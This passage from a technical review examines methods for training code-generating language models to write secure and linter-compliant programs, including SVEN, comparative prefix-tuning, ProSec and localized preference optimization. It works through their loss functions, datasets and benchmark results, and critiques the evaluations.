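The main results are for CodeGen, an open model now long out of date. He and Vechev gave it 18 partly written programs, each designed to invite a particular weakness, and had it complete each one 25 times. They removed duplicates and programs that did not compile, then checked the rest with CodeQL, GitHub's security analyzer. On the 2.7-billion-parameter version, the secure prefix raised the share of secure programs from 59.1% to 92.3%, and the vulnerable prefix lowered it to 36.8%. The secure prefix also raised the share from 53.4% to 77.1% on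 four types of weakness outside the training data, but only from 49.1% to 57.3% on thirteen others.

The prefix seemed to preserve most of the model's correctness. On HumanEval, pass@1 fell from 14.0% to 11.7% and pass@100 from 41.6% to 41.0%. But HumanEval's problems are simple and seldom involve code with a security risk, so these scores are weak evidence of correctness on the programs that the prefix changes most.

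Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, closed that gap by writing functional tests for 91 security prompts. They ran the same CodeGen model with and without He and Vechev's published prefix:

| | CodeGen | CodeGen with SVEN |
|---|---|---|
| Secure, among programs that compile | 53.65% | 71.91% |
| Correct (pass@1) | 49.89% | 42.95% |
| Both secure and correct | 26.07% | 29.14% |

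The prefix's 18-point gain in security falls to 3 points when programs must also work correctly. The prompts cover 34 types of weakness, and SVEN was trained on nine of them, which helps explain why the security rate is lower than 92.3%. Changing how the original model picks its tokens helped more than the prefix did. With beam sampling, which keeps several partial programs at once, CodeGen reached 33.77% on the combined measure of security and correctness without further training.

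Results got worse on some individual prompts. On one that asks for a web page with a greeting, all of SVEN's programs counted as secure, compared with 22.8% of the original model's, but only 4% were both secure and correct, compared with 18% of the original's. On another, which asks for code to remove an email address from a database, the hardened model sent the database the query `SELECT ?`, which can't be attacked but doesn't remove the address.

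Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, found the same pattern with a newer model and a larger benchmark. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite had written working but vulnerable code for 146 tasks. With SVEN, 69 of those programs became secure but stopped working, and in three quarters of these the model had left out the vulnerable part. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) adds that small changes to the prompt, such as a few lines of dead code, considerably weaken SVEN and two other defenses.

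SVEN's losses don't directly protect against this. The KL penalty keeps next-token probabilities close to the original model's on the unchanged tokens of the training programs. He and Vechev call this only "an indirect proxy" for correct code and suggest rewards from unit tests as a next step. Later security training still used paired data, but often without the prefix. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, for example, trains all the model's parameters, even in its own implementation of SVEN.

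### One prefix, with both programs in the loss

Lu and colleagues introduced comparative prefix-tuning in the first version of their paper, in March 2025. Their revision replaces the prefix with LoRA and uses SVEN as a baseline. Lu and colleagues object that SVEN conditions on one program at a time and lacks an explicit contrast. SVEN never compares the good program with the bad one, but it does have a contrastive term, so this objection is too strong.

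The new method trains a single prefix, for high-quality code, and scores both programs of a pair under it. The score counts only the tokens that the mask marks as changed:

$$s_m(x) = \sum_t m_t \ln P(x_t), \qquad L_{\text{rank}} = -\ln \sigma\big(s_m(x^+) - s_m(x^-)\big)$$

A language-modeling term trains the prefix to imitate the marked tokens of the compliant program, and a KL penalty applies to the unmarked tokens. There is no second prefix to discard after training, so the prefix that developers install has to produce the whole margin. But likelihood displacement is still possible.

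The mask does not change the ranking loss for some pairs. In `label`, the tokens before the `else` cancel in the margin even without a mask. The final `return "non-negative"` is indented in only one version, so a line-by-line comparison marks it as changed in both. With the invented log-likelihoods from before, the masked score falls from −5 to −6 for the compliant program and from −3 to −7 for the violating one. The margin rises from −2 to +1, as it did without a mask, and most of the gain still comes from tokens after the decision.

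The mask helps when an edit leaves later lines unchanged, for example when a repair only adds a check near the top of a function. Those later lines then contribute nothing to the margin, and the KL penalty discourages any change in how the model continues.

### Pairs from model-written programs

Lu and colleagues sampled programs from a language model for the 10,000 tasks in APPS, a collection of Python programming problems with tests, and looked for two programs for the same task that Pylint scored differently. This takes much less work than reading commits to collect human fixes, and it doesn't depend on anyone having already repaired the fault.

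Lu and colleagues considered two programs for pairing only if the better one scored at least 1 point higher on Pylint's ten-point scale and their bag-of-words similarity was above 0.4. They then ranked the candidates by a combined score with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. This gave one pair for each of 4,436 tasks, which they split into training, validation and test sets in the ratio 8:1:1.

Bag-of-words similarity compares how often each word or symbol occurs and ignores order, so it treats `a - b` and `b - a` as identical. A threshold of 0.4 is also low enough to admit pairs of programs that solve the task in different ways. For such pairs, the mask marks most of both programs rather than isolating a fault, which leaves few tokens for the KL penalty to apply to.

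Lu and colleagues present as a success a pair of outputs that solve the same task in very different ways. The task is to count the most frequent item in a list. The original Code Llama sorted the list and counted runs of equal items, and Pylint reported an unnecessary `else` after a `return` and an `if` that a call to `max` could replace. The trained model counted the items in a dictionary instead, and Pylint reported no findings. It also stopped reordering the caller's list, an improvement unrelated to either rule. If these two programs had been a training pair, a line-by-line comparison would have marked every line except the opening line and `return 0`. The loss would then have favored dictionaries over sorting as much as it favored dropping the `else`.

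Correctness is the other weak point. Many APPS tasks were too hard for the models of the time, and the selection fallback allows pairs in which neither program passes a test. In such pairs, the compliant program is wrong but has a better Pylint score, and the language-modeling term trains the model to write its changed parts. The mask also includes differences related to the bug and does not distinguish them from differences in style.

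The test tasks passed the same selection as the training tasks. For each one, sampling had produced two programs with scores at least 1 point apart, so a better-scoring program was attainable even before training. The data excluded tasks where every sample had the same faults. This selection probably makes the results on APPS look somewhat better than they would on a random set of tasks.

### A score that measures density

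The selection depends on Pylint's score, so its formula matters. With E, W, R and C for the numbers of error, warning, refactor and convention findings and S for the number of statements, the default, as Oxford RSE gives it in a Python training course, is

$$\text{score} = 10 - 10 \cdot \frac{5E + W + R + C}{S}$$

An error lowers the Pylint score as much as five findings of any other type. The Caesar cipher script from Pylint's tutorial has 19 statements, so each of its findings lowers the score by about 0.53 points.

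Because of the division by S, the score measures findings per statement. Longer programs can therefore score higher with the same faults. The table below applies the formula to `label`, counting only the R1705 finding and leaving out any about missing descriptions:

| Version | Statements | Findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the `else` | 4 | 1 | 7.50 |
| With the `else`; each branch stores its text in a variable before returning it | 6 | 1 | 8.33 |
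| With the `else` and three additional clean statements | 7 | 1 | 8.57 |
| With the `else` and sixteen additional clean statements | 20 | 1 | 9.50 |
| Without the `else` | 4 | 0 | 10.00 |

Adding three clean statements raises the function's score by more than a point. Under the selection rules, the padded version could then serve as the compliant program and the shorter one as the violating program, although both contain the same `else`. A model trained on such a pair would learn to write more statements.

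Conversely, removing clean but redundant lines from a program lowers its score if the findings remain. Pylint lets users replace the formula, so a research team could drop the division or weight findings by importance. But a plain count of findings favors short programs, so it is safer to compare only programs of similar length or, better, to require that a particular finding disappears.

### What changed in Code Llama's programs

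Lu and colleagues trained prefixes for three models, Code Llama with 7 billion parameters, StarCoder2 with 7 billion and Phi-2 with 2.7 billion. Code Llama was the main one. On HumanEval, whose tasks were not in the training data, its prefix improved the average Pylint score and the pass rates together:

| | Original | With prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Pylint score | 5.44 | 6.79 |
| Pass@5 | 46.6% | 49.5% |
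| Pass@10 | 53.0% | 57.5% |
| Pass@100 | 73.9% | 77.0% |

The rise in pass@5 amounts to about five of the 164 tasks, so the fair conclusion is that correctness didn't suffer. Lu and colleagues conclude the same for APPS. They ran the linter and the tests on the same tasks, which improves on SVEN's original evaluation, but the table doesn't give the share of programs that both pass the tests and have no linter findings.

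The counts for individual rules are more informative than the average. For each of 443 tasks, Lu and colleagues took up to ten valid programs from the original model and from the trained one:

| Rule | Original | With prefix |
|---|---|---|
| R1705, unnecessary `else` after `return` | 620 | 64 |
| C0200, loop over positions where `enumerate` would do | 446 | 90 |
| W0612, unused variable | 457 | 281 |
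| W0613, unused argument | 139 | 19 |
| R0911, too many return statements | 124 | 208 |
| R1710, inconsistent return statements | 119 | 173 |
| R0912, too many branches | 68 | 157 |
| W0104, statement without effect | 34 | 70 |

Error findings fell from 13 to 1, and total findings across all the listed rules fell by about half, from 2,795 to 1,313. Lu and colleagues report a "significant reduction" for 54 of the 63 rules, but that includes seven whose counts did not change. Counts fell for 47 rules and rose for nine.

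Two rules, R1705 and C0200, account for more than 60% of the net drop. The fall in refactor findings from 1,473 to 746 overstates the improvement in structure, because without R1705 they fell by only a fifth, from 853 to 682. Functions with too many branches became more than twice as common, and they matter far more to a maintainer than an unnecessary `else`.

Lu and colleagues suggest that R0912 was too rare in the training pairs or too complex to learn. A more specific possible explanation is that R0912 has little effect on the density score. With Pylint's usual limit of twelve branches, an `if` chain that breaks the rule contains about 26 statements, so one finding lowers the score by 0.38 points, far less than the 1-point gap required to select a pair. R0911 has the same problem. Its usual limit is six returns, and a function with seven has about 14 statements, so one finding lowers the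 score by 0.71 points. R1705 lowers the score by 2.5 points in a function as short as `label`. The selection could therefore pick a pair because of R1705 alone, but hardly ever because of R0911 or R0912.

Findings under those two rules could still enter the data when other findings caused the score gap, but they could equally be in the higher-scoring program. Program length makes that more likely. Before training, programs with an R0912 finding had an average score of 7.74, the highest for any rule with more than one finding, so selecting by score would often treat such programs as good examples. Nobody has tested this explanation by repeating the training with a different score, but it fits the two rules better than complexity alone, because the model learned to avoid other structural faults.

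R1710 needs another explanation, since it can occur in very short functions. Pylint reports it when some paths through a function return a value and others return nothing. In the failure Lu and colleagues show, the trained model wrote a bare `return` where the rule requires `return None`. They searched the training data and found just one pair that showed this correction. A dataset made only from a model's own samples will have few such pairs for any mistake the model almost always makes. Human fixes or deliberate repairs can supply the missing pairs.

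### How four reviewers judged the programs

Lu and colleagues also asked three graduate students and a faculty member to compare 100 pairs of programs, one from the original Code Llama and one from the trained model, without knowing which was which. On average, the reviewers preferred the trained model's program in 67.3% of the pairs and the original's in 20.7%, and they saw no clear difference in 12%.

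This is better evidence of a visible improvement than the Pylint score, because the reviewers looked at whole programs. But they had a refresher on coding standards and code smells just before the review, which probably drew their attention to the faults that linters report. The faculty member preferred the original program in 31 pairs, compared with 14 to 19 for the students. The reported agreement of 83% is also inflated, because it measures how often each reviewer sided with a majority that included their own vote. And the reviewers judged programs for short, self-contained problems that they would never have to maintain, so it was easy to overlook the difficulties caused by a function with too many branches.

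## Training on repairs of single linter findings

Comparative prefix-tuning originally used pairs of separate attempts at the same task, so besides a removed `else`, the two programs could differ in algorithm and length, and one could contain a bug. For the 2026 revision of their paper, Lu and colleagues built a new dataset in which the compliant program is a repaired copy of the violating one, and each repair targets a single finding. They also gave the edited tokens adjustable weights in the loss.

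### One rule set from three analyzers

The earlier dataset relied on Pylint's overall score. The new one relies on individual rules from Pylint, Flake8 and SonarQube, which Lu and colleagues sorted into Pylint's four categories:

| | Error | Warning | Convention | Refactor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pylint | 126 | 133 | 50 | 59 | 368 |
| Flake8 | 31 | 23 | 73 | 2 | 129 |
| SonarQube | 48 | 61 | 72 | 51 | 232 |
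| Sum | 205 | 217 | 195 | 112 | 729 |
| After merging duplicates | 142 | 160 | 128 | 97 | 527 |

Many of the rules are duplicates. For instance, Pylint reports an unused local variable as W0612, and Flake8 reports it as F841. To find duplicates, Lu and colleagues ran each rule on example programs and compared the positions and messages of the findings across tools. Without this step, one fault could count two or three times and produce several sets of nearly identical pairs.

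The tools overlap least in their refactor rules, which cover program structure. Merging removed only 15 of the 112 refactor rules, compared with about a third of the convention rules. That leaves 97 refactor rules, while Pylint alone has 59. Maintainers care more about refactor findings than convention findings, so the additional refactor rules are probably the main benefit of adding the other tools. The error rules probably contribute few pairs, because the next step discards every program that fails a test.

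Selecting pairs by rule also avoids the padding problem of Pylint's score, because a pair qualifies only when a particular finding disappears. Even a function whose only fault is too many branches (R0912) can now produce a pair.

### From 500,000 samples to 3,106 pairs

The model to be trained, such as DeepSeek-Coder with 7 billion parameters, generates the violating programs. Lu and colleagues gave it 5,000 training tasks from APPS, sampled 100 programs for each, and kept only those that passed every test, whereas some pairs in the earlier dataset contained no working program. Sampling this many programs helps with difficult tasks, since a model that solves a task 2% of the time has an 87% chance of producing at least one working program in 100 attempts. Tasks that the model never solves are still excluded, so the data lean toward tasks that are easy for it.

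Lu and colleagues then ran the analyzers on the working programs and, for each type of finding, selected up to 50 programs that had it. They asked GPT-4 to repair one finding in each program by changing only the statements the analyzer had flagged. They then reran the analyzers and tests and kept a repair only if the target finding was gone and the program still passed the tests.

In one of the resulting pairs, the program reads numbers from its input. The violating version has a loop that hands them on one at a time:

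```python
for t in map(int, line.split()):
    yield t
```

The compliant version does the same in one statement, and the rest of the program is unchanged:

```python
yield from map(int, line.split())
```

An outside repairer can also correct mistakes that the model almost always makes, such as the bare `return` under R1710. Because edits must be small, the repairs keep the algorithm and most of the code the same, and 63.0% of them change fewer than 10% of the tokens. Another 5.0% change more than half, which Lu and colleagues attribute to structural faults that need a larger rewrite.

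The 3,106 pairs cover 164 types of finding, an average of about 19 pairs per type, and the remaining rules have none. The limit of 50 programs should prevent common findings such as R1705 from crowding out the others, but it is unclear whether the limit applies to each task or to the whole dataset. The published pseudocode applies it to each task. A nearly universal finding, such as a missing description at the top of the file, could then produce thousands of candidates, and a handful of rules could still dominate the data. The small total fits better with a limit across the whole dataset, or with checks that rejected most of the repairs.

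Instead of training the smaller model, one could have GPT-4 repair the programs it writes. Lu and colleagues object that this requires repeated rounds of checking and correction, costs more, and still doesn't guarantee that every finding disappears. They use GPT-4 once, to build the training data, so that the smaller model writes cleaner code on its first attempt.

### The cheapest repair

Asking for minimal edits can favor repairs that remove a finding without improving the code. In Pylint's example that turns digits into words, replacing the branches with a dictionary and deleting the final `else` both remove the R0912 finding, but the deletion leaves the function as hard to follow as before. The deletion is the smaller edit, and neither the analyzers nor the tests distinguish between the two repairs.

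This affects structural rules more than style rules. The smallest repair is usually the best one for an unnecessary `else` or an unused variable, but a good repair for deep nesting or too many branches often means reorganizing the function. The large edits in 5.0% of pairs, only about 155 programs, suggest that GPT-4 sometimes reorganized functions.

The tests are also a weak check on some repairs. APPS tests compare a program's output with the expected output on a set of inputs, so a repair that changes only how the program handles other inputs would pass. Restricting the edit to the flagged statements reduces that risk, which is a good reason to accept the drawback for simple rules.

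### Weights at the first difference

Training gives every token in the edited lines a weight that depends on the current model's preference. To find the edited lines, Lu and colleagues compare the two programs line by line. Let yᵢ⁺ and yᵢ⁻ be the tokens at position i of the compliant and the violating program. The weight of the compliant token is

$$w_i^+ = 1 + \text{clip}\left(\frac{P(y_i^- \mid x^+_{<i})}{P(y_i^+ \mid x^+_{<i}) + \varepsilon},\; 0,\; 2\right)$$

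where x⁺₍<i₎ is the compliant program up to that position. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero, and the clip function limits the fraction to the range from 0 to 2. The weight therefore lies between 1 and 3. The violating token's weight follows the same formula with the two tokens exchanged and the violating program as the context.

In `label`, the programs first differ at `return` and `else`. The text before this point is the same, so both weights use the same two probabilities. If the model gives `else` a probability of 0.6 and `return` 0.3, the weight is 1 + 0.6/0.3 = 3 for `return`, the compliant token, and 1 + 0.3/0.6 = 1.5 for `else`, the violating token.

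The weights multiply the tokens' log-probabilities in the ranking loss. At this position the loss therefore pushes `return` up twice as hard as it pushes `else` down. That should reduce likelihood displacement, much as DPO-Shift does by shrinking the rejected answer's part of the loss. But the asymmetry reverses once the model has learned the preference:

| P(`else`) | P(`return`) | Weight on `else` | Weight on `return` | Margin without weights | Margin with weights |
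|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 3 | −0.69 | −2.85 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 3 | 1.13 | 2.08 | 6.66 |

The margins include only this one position. Lu and colleagues describe the scheme as giving less emphasis to tokens that the model already predicts well. This is true of the compliant token, but the violating token gets its highest weight when it is already unlikely.

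The reversal does little harm in a pair with no other differences. In the last row, the weights reduce the strength of an update under the ranking loss from 0.11 to 0.0013, so by then the pair has almost no effect on the model. In the first row, they raise the strength from 0.67 to 0.95. The weights therefore concentrate training on the positions that the model still gets wrong.

A repair that adds text is more of a problem. In the docstring example, the eight additional tokens lowered the compliant program's log-likelihood by about 4.1. That is enough to keep the ranking loss active even after the model has learned the deciding token. With the weight of 3, training then keeps lowering the probability of a violating token that is already rare, which easily widens the margin but moves little probability to the compliant token.

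The cap on the fraction also means that the compliant token gets the maximum weight once the violating token is twice as likely. The scheme therefore gives `return` the same weight whether its probability is 0.3 or 0.01.

Lu and colleagues recompute the weights from the current model during training, but they treat each weight as a fixed number when they calculate the update. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss by changing the weights.

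### When the model disagrees with the label

In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) use nearly the opposite rule. They also compare tokens position by position, pad the shorter answer, and recompute the weights as the model changes. But they give both tokens at a position the same weight, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the rejected token than to the preferred one. They take this as a sign that the annotator may have picked the wrong answer.

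Zhu and colleagues' weight is 1.5 × exp(−0.3 × gap). Each token gets a percentile rank, from 0 to 1, among all token probabilities in the batch, and the gap is the rejected token's rank minus the preferred token's. The weight therefore ranges from about 1.1 to 2.0, which is narrower than Lu and colleagues' range of 1 to 3. Zhu and colleagues tested it on chat data after reversing 30% of the labels. LLaMA2-7B's answers then won 67.6% of comparisons judged by a GPT model, compared with 56.8% after ordinary DPO.

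Which rule is better depends on how many labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues' analysis shows that when fewer than half of the labels are reversed, at random, their rule of reducing weights removes more good signal than noise early in training. Lu and colleagues should have far fewer wrong labels, because they confirmed that each repair removes the finding and that the program still works. In such data, a model that prefers the violating token is usually wrong, so a higher weight makes sense.

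The check can't detect false alarms, however. If an analyzer flags good code and GPT-4 rewrites it to satisfy the rule, the finding disappears and the tests pass. The model may rightly prefer the original, and the adaptive weight then strengthens the push toward GPT-4's worse version.

### After the programs diverge

The comparison by position becomes less meaningful after the first difference. A repair that inserts or deletes tokens shifts everything after it, so position i may hold a bracket in one program and a variable name in the other. Lu and colleagues chose this comparison deliberately, and say it is meant to compare the tokens written at the same step rather than tokens with the same role. Since each token affects the ones after it, they expect a better choice at the first difference to guide the rest.

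In `label` the edited lines compare roughly like this, with tokens simplified:

| Compliant program | Violating program | Weight, compliant | Weight, violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indentation | Indentation | 2 | 2 |
| `return` | `else` | 3 | 1.5 |
| `"non-negative"` | `:` | About 1 | About 1 |

In the third row, a colon is almost impossible after `return`, and a string is almost impossible directly after `else`, so both fractions are close to zero and both weights are close to 1. The violating program's remaining tokens also have weights of about 1. Once the programs diverge, the scheme usually has almost no effect, because one program's token rarely fits the other program's context.

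Identical tokens are an exception. If an edited line has the same token at the same position in both programs, the fraction is 1 and the weight is 2, whatever the model predicts. This happens to the indentation above, and would happen to the rest of a line after a repair that replaces one name with another of the same length in tokens. These tokens are unrelated to the finding, but they would get more weight than a compliant token that the model has just learned to prefer. The extra weight cancels in the ranking loss before the first difference between the programs, but not after it, because the contexts then differ. This is a flaw in the formula unless the code skips identical tokens.

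The weights do help with the dilution problem in the earlier example, where `else` stayed the likelier choice although the loss had improved. The deciding token accounted for only 42% of the improvement in the margin there. With the adaptive weights held at their starting values (3 for `return` and 1.13 for `else`), the same changes in probability raise its share to 65%. Learning the right choice now improves the margin more than becoming worse at finishing the violating program does.

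In its examples, *GAW-PO* (2026), a preference method that calculates token weights from gradients, also tends to give larger weights to tokens near the point where the rejected answer goes wrong. When an answer uses a code block against instructions, the marker that opens the block gets a larger weight than the one that closes it, and text that the answer copied correctly gets little weight. Lu and colleagues' weights never fall below 1, so tokens that merely follow from the mistake count as much as any unedited token.

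### The three-part loss

The weighted score of a program is

$$s_w(x) = \sum_t m_t \ln P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where m_t is the adaptive weight in the edited lines and 1 everywhere else. In the earlier version, tokens outside the edit had a weight of 0 and didn't affect the ranking. The revision brings them back, so unchanged code after a repair can influence the margin again. The full loss adds three terms:

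$$L = -a\, s_w(x^+) \;-\; b \ln \sigma\big(s_w(x^+) - s_w(x^-)\big) \;+\; c \sum_{t \in N} \text{KL}_t$$

The first term trains the model to imitate the compliant program. The second is the ranking loss with the adaptive weights. The third is the KL penalty, which applies only to N, the positions outside the edited lines.

Lu and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5 for each coefficient on validation data and chose the combination that gave the best balance between few findings and working programs:

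| | Imitation, a | Ranking, b | KL penalty, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The two terms can differ in influence even when their coefficients are equal, because the imitation term always pushes the compliant tokens up at full strength, while the ranking loss pushes less as the margin grows. In the example with `else` at 0.6 and `return` at 0.3, counting only that position, DeepSeek-Coder's settings give a combined push of about 5.8 on `return` and a push of about 1.4 against `else`. With Qwen2.5-Coder's settings, the figures are 14.3 and 5.7. DeepSeek-Coder's training is therefore closer to ordinary fine-tuning on good programs, while Qwen2.5-Coder's depends more on the contrast between good and bad programs.

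This matters for displacement because, in the two-parameter example, the compliant program kept its probability when the imitation term had 0.6 times the weight of the ranking loss. The ratio is 1 for DeepSeek-Coder and 0.25 for Qwen2.5-Coder. Without the adaptive weights and the KL penalty, DeepSeek-Coder's ratio would make both programs in that example more likely, while Qwen2.5-Coder's would make both less likely until the ranking loss weakened. A real model could behave differently, but a setting that works for one model may work poorly for another.

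The KL penalty is most useful for small repairs, because when a repair changes only one statement, the penalty covers most of the program. It also limits how far the ranking loss can widen the margin through unchanged tokens that follow the repair. But it doesn't help at the end of `label`, because the last line counts as edited.

Two of the terms also preserve faults that a pair doesn't target. GPT-4 repairs one finding and leaves the others, so a "compliant" program from an R1705 pair may still lack a description or have an unused variable. When both programs share such a fault, the ranking loss doesn't directly reward or penalize it. But the imitation term trains the model to reproduce it, and the KL penalty keeps the model close to its original behavior on the unedited lines. Missing descriptions become rarer only if the pairs that target them outweigh all the other pairs whose compliant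 programs lack one. Repairing every finding in the compliant program would avoid this, but the programs in each pair would again differ in many ways at once.

### LoRA settings and training time

Lu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned versions of DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. They used LoRA corrections of rank 32 with a scaling factor of 16. Standard LoRA multiplies each correction by the scaling factor divided by the rank, which here is 0.5. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of this rank has 262,144 trainable numbers, 1.6% as many as the matrix.

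Lu and colleagues used the AdamW optimizer with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a batch size of 1, so the model processed one pair at a time. A single bad repair can therefore determine the direction of a gradient. They limited the gradient's length to 1, which keeps any one pair from causing a very large change to the model.

Training DeepSeek-Coder took about two and a half hours on one A6000 graphics card with 48 GB of memory, in three passes through the data of 49 minutes each. That is just under a second per pair. On the same data, DPO took 45 minutes per pass and SVEN took 60. Supervised fine-tuning took 20 because it uses only the compliant programs. The adaptive weights therefore add little to the time it takes to train on pairs.

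The training time leaves out most of the work. Anyone repeating the process for a new model first has to sample half a million programs, test them, run three analyzers and pay for the GPT-4 repairs. They may also have to search for new coefficients, and trying all 125 combinations with full training runs would take about 300 hours on the same card.

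## Pairs of vulnerable and secure programs

Lu and colleagues could check every repair because the APPS tasks come with tests. Security training usually has no such check. Its tasks are to write programs such as a login page or a file upload, and which program in a pair counts as compliant depends only on an analyzer's output. SVEN's pairs at least came from fixes that developers had made to real software. In later methods, models write both programs, which ends the shortage of data but leaves open whether the secure program still does what the task requires.

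### Tasks that bring out a model's own weaknesses

Usable human fixes are scarce. SafeCoder, the method from *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, collected only 465 fixes from 145 million commits. In *PROSEC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2025) cite this scarcity as a reason to make a model produce vulnerable programs on purpose. Their method, ProSec, dates from 2024, and the models in its experiments are long out of date.

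Only about 0.7% of the ordinary coding tasks in a standard training set lead to vulnerable code, so Xu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku to create tasks that do so more often. For each combination of programming language and weakness, they asked the model which kinds of programs tend to have that weakness. They then had it rewrite ordinary tasks to match, and told it not to mention the weakness or ask for unsafe code. For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a web page, a suitable task is to display text from users on a page. They generated 10,000 tasks per weakness, at a cost of about $5, and kept the 2,000 most varied. These tasks produced 25 times as much vulnerable code as ordinary ones.

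The model in training then answers each task several times. An analyzer picks out the vulnerable answers, and the same model repairs them with the analyzer's finding in its prompt. If the repair passes the analyzer, the original and the repair form a pair. Lu and colleagues needed GPT-4 for this step, but Xu and colleagues found that a model can often repair a weakness that it doesn't avoid without being prompted.

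Pairing a vulnerable answer with any other answer that passes the analyzer is simpler, but it may not teach the model how to avoid the vulnerability. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the task is to list the files in a directory. The vulnerable program inserts the user's text into an operating system command. Another answer runs a fixed example command instead. The analyzer reports no finding for it, but the model learns nothing from it about handling a user's text safely.

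Some repairs are useless too. Without running the programs, Xu and colleagues filtered out repairs that were very short, had syntax errors, nearly duplicated another repair, or replaced part of the code with a comment that it "remains unchanged".

### Ordinary tasks as a counterweight

A model trained only on such pairs may apply the repairs everywhere. For example, escaping special characters is right for a web page but corrupts the output of a program that prints to a terminal. ProSec therefore adds a second kind of pair, built on the ordinary task from which the security task was derived. In these pairs, the model's normal answer is preferred and the security repair is rejected.

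To choose among these ordinary pairs, Xu and colleagues first train the model on the security pairs alone for 1,000 steps and save a copy every 100 steps. For each copy, they measure the average log-likelihood per token of the normal answer to the ordinary task and of the repair on the security task. Suppose the normal answer goes from −0.50 to −0.55 to −0.62 over three copies while the repair goes from −0.90 to −0.70 to −0.60. The normal answer becomes less likely each time the repair becomes more likely, so this ordinary pair gets the highest possible score and should go into the training data. Xu and colleagues keep the two highest-scoring ordinary pairs for each security pair, then drop the lowest-scoring fifth of those.

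They trained on the mixture with SimPO and measured security with 694 prompts from the benchmark Purple Llama. The last column gives pass@1 on a version of HumanEval in several programming languages:

| Model | Training pairs | Vulnerable programs | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | None | 50.6% | 32.4% |
| | SafeCoder | 44.7% | 28.9% |
| | ProSec | 33.5% | 34.2% |
| Code Llama 7B | None | 52.0% | 24.9% |
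| | SafeCoder | 40.3% | 27.8% |
| | ProSec | 26.0% | 29.0% |

The benefit depends on the language. ProSec cut Code Llama's rate of vulnerable C programs from 67.2% to 32.5%, but its Python rate of 20.0% was no better than the 19.7% from training on SafeCoder's data. ProSec's larger dataset explains only part of its advantage over SafeCoder. When Xu and colleagues cut ProSec's data to the size of SafeCoder's, Phi-3-mini still wrote less vulnerable code on a sample of the prompts (28.9% against 33.1%). Without this training, Phi-3-mini came close to the full ProSec result when it could revise each flagged program up to five times, and did better with ten attempts.

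An experiment that varied the number of ordinary pairs showed that measuring security alone can favor a model that has lost most of its ability to program. When Phi-3-mini was trained with a tenth of the ordinary pairs, 5.9% of its programs were vulnerable, compared with 25.6% when it was trained with seven tenths. But its score on ordinary tasks fell from 42.8% before training to 15.3% with a tenth of the pairs, while it rose to 45.1% with seven tenths.

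### A preference loss on the changed tokens

ProSec's loss covers whole programs. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025), by researchers at Stony Brook University, Microsoft Research and the University of Central Florida, introduces localized preference optimization (LPO), which restricts the loss to the tokens that differ within a pair. The paper also introduces a Python dataset, DiSCo.

Each DiSCo prompt combines one of 534 known security issues with one of 75 libraries that often cause them. GPT-4o wrote a vulnerable program, a secure version with minimal changes, an explanation of why each is vulnerable or secure, and a short task description. The analyzers CodeQL and Bandit still found security issues in 37.4% of the "secure" programs. When GPT-4o revised these programs with the findings in its prompt, the share fell to 12.7%. Two more rounds lowered it to 9.4% but filled the programs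 with unnecessary layers of protection, and a model trained on them did worse in both security and correctness. The final dataset, with one round of revision, has 9,987 pairs covering 431 types of weakness and cost about $100.

The pairs come without tests, so a broken program can go unnoticed, as in the paper's own example. The task is to fetch data from a web address. The vulnerable program uses an outdated encryption protocol and turns off the certificate check, but it would crash before either had any effect, because it passes `requests.get` an argument that the function doesn't accept. The secure program drops the old protocol and turns the check back on. It also adds a time limit, a check for error responses, and a block that prints any error and returns nothing. A text comparison marks all these additions as security-relevant, although most of them have nothing to do with the weakness.

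Training has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write a short security analysis followed by the secure program. The analysis names the weakness and explains why one version has it and the other doesn't. The second stage uses the LPO loss. With s_m(x) for the log-likelihood of the marked tokens, as in comparative prefix-tuning, and |x| for the length of the whole program in tokens, the loss is

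$$\Delta = \beta\left(\frac{s_m(x^+)}{|x^+|} - \frac{s_m(x^-)}{|x^-|}\right), \qquad L_{\text{LPO}} = -\ln \sigma(\Delta - \gamma) \;-\; \alpha \sum_t (1 - m_t)\ln P(x^+_t)$$

The second term is an imitation loss on the unmarked tokens, including the security analysis. Without that term, and with every program token marked, the loss is the same as SimPO's. The constant γ sets a target for Δ, which keeps the gradient strong until the marked tokens of the two programs differ greatly in probability.

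The settings are β = 10, γ = 5.4 and α = 0.05. On average, the marked tokens make up 26.1% of a secure program and 15.6% of a vulnerable one. If the model gives the secure program's marked tokens an average log-probability of −0.5 (a probability of about 0.6), the average for the vulnerable program's marked tokens must fall to about −4.3 (a probability of 0.014) for Δ to reach 5.4.

SVEN and comparative prefix-tuning apply their imitation terms to the changed tokens, which helps prevent likelihood displacement there. LPO's imitation term protects only the rest of the program, so nothing in its second stage directly prevents the repair from becoming less probable. That stage relies on the first having already trained the model to write secure code.

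### How much the mask contributes

The comparison with unlocalized losses looks decisive at first. These are the results for StarCoder2 with 7 billion parameters. The security figure is the share of valid programs on the benchmark SecurityEval in which CodeQL or Bandit found any security issue:

| Training on DiSCo | Insecure programs | Pass@1 on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 33.2% |
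| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| DPO | 31.8% | 38.4% |
| SimPO | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| LPO without its imitation term | 8.0% | 27.4% |
| LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |

DPO and SimPO were within half a point of supervised fine-tuning on both measures, so they seem to have barely changed the model. But SimPO used β = 2 and γ = 0.5, a much gentler setting than LPO's, and ProSec got large reductions from SimPO on whole programs. The table therefore doesn't rule out that an unlocalized loss can work.

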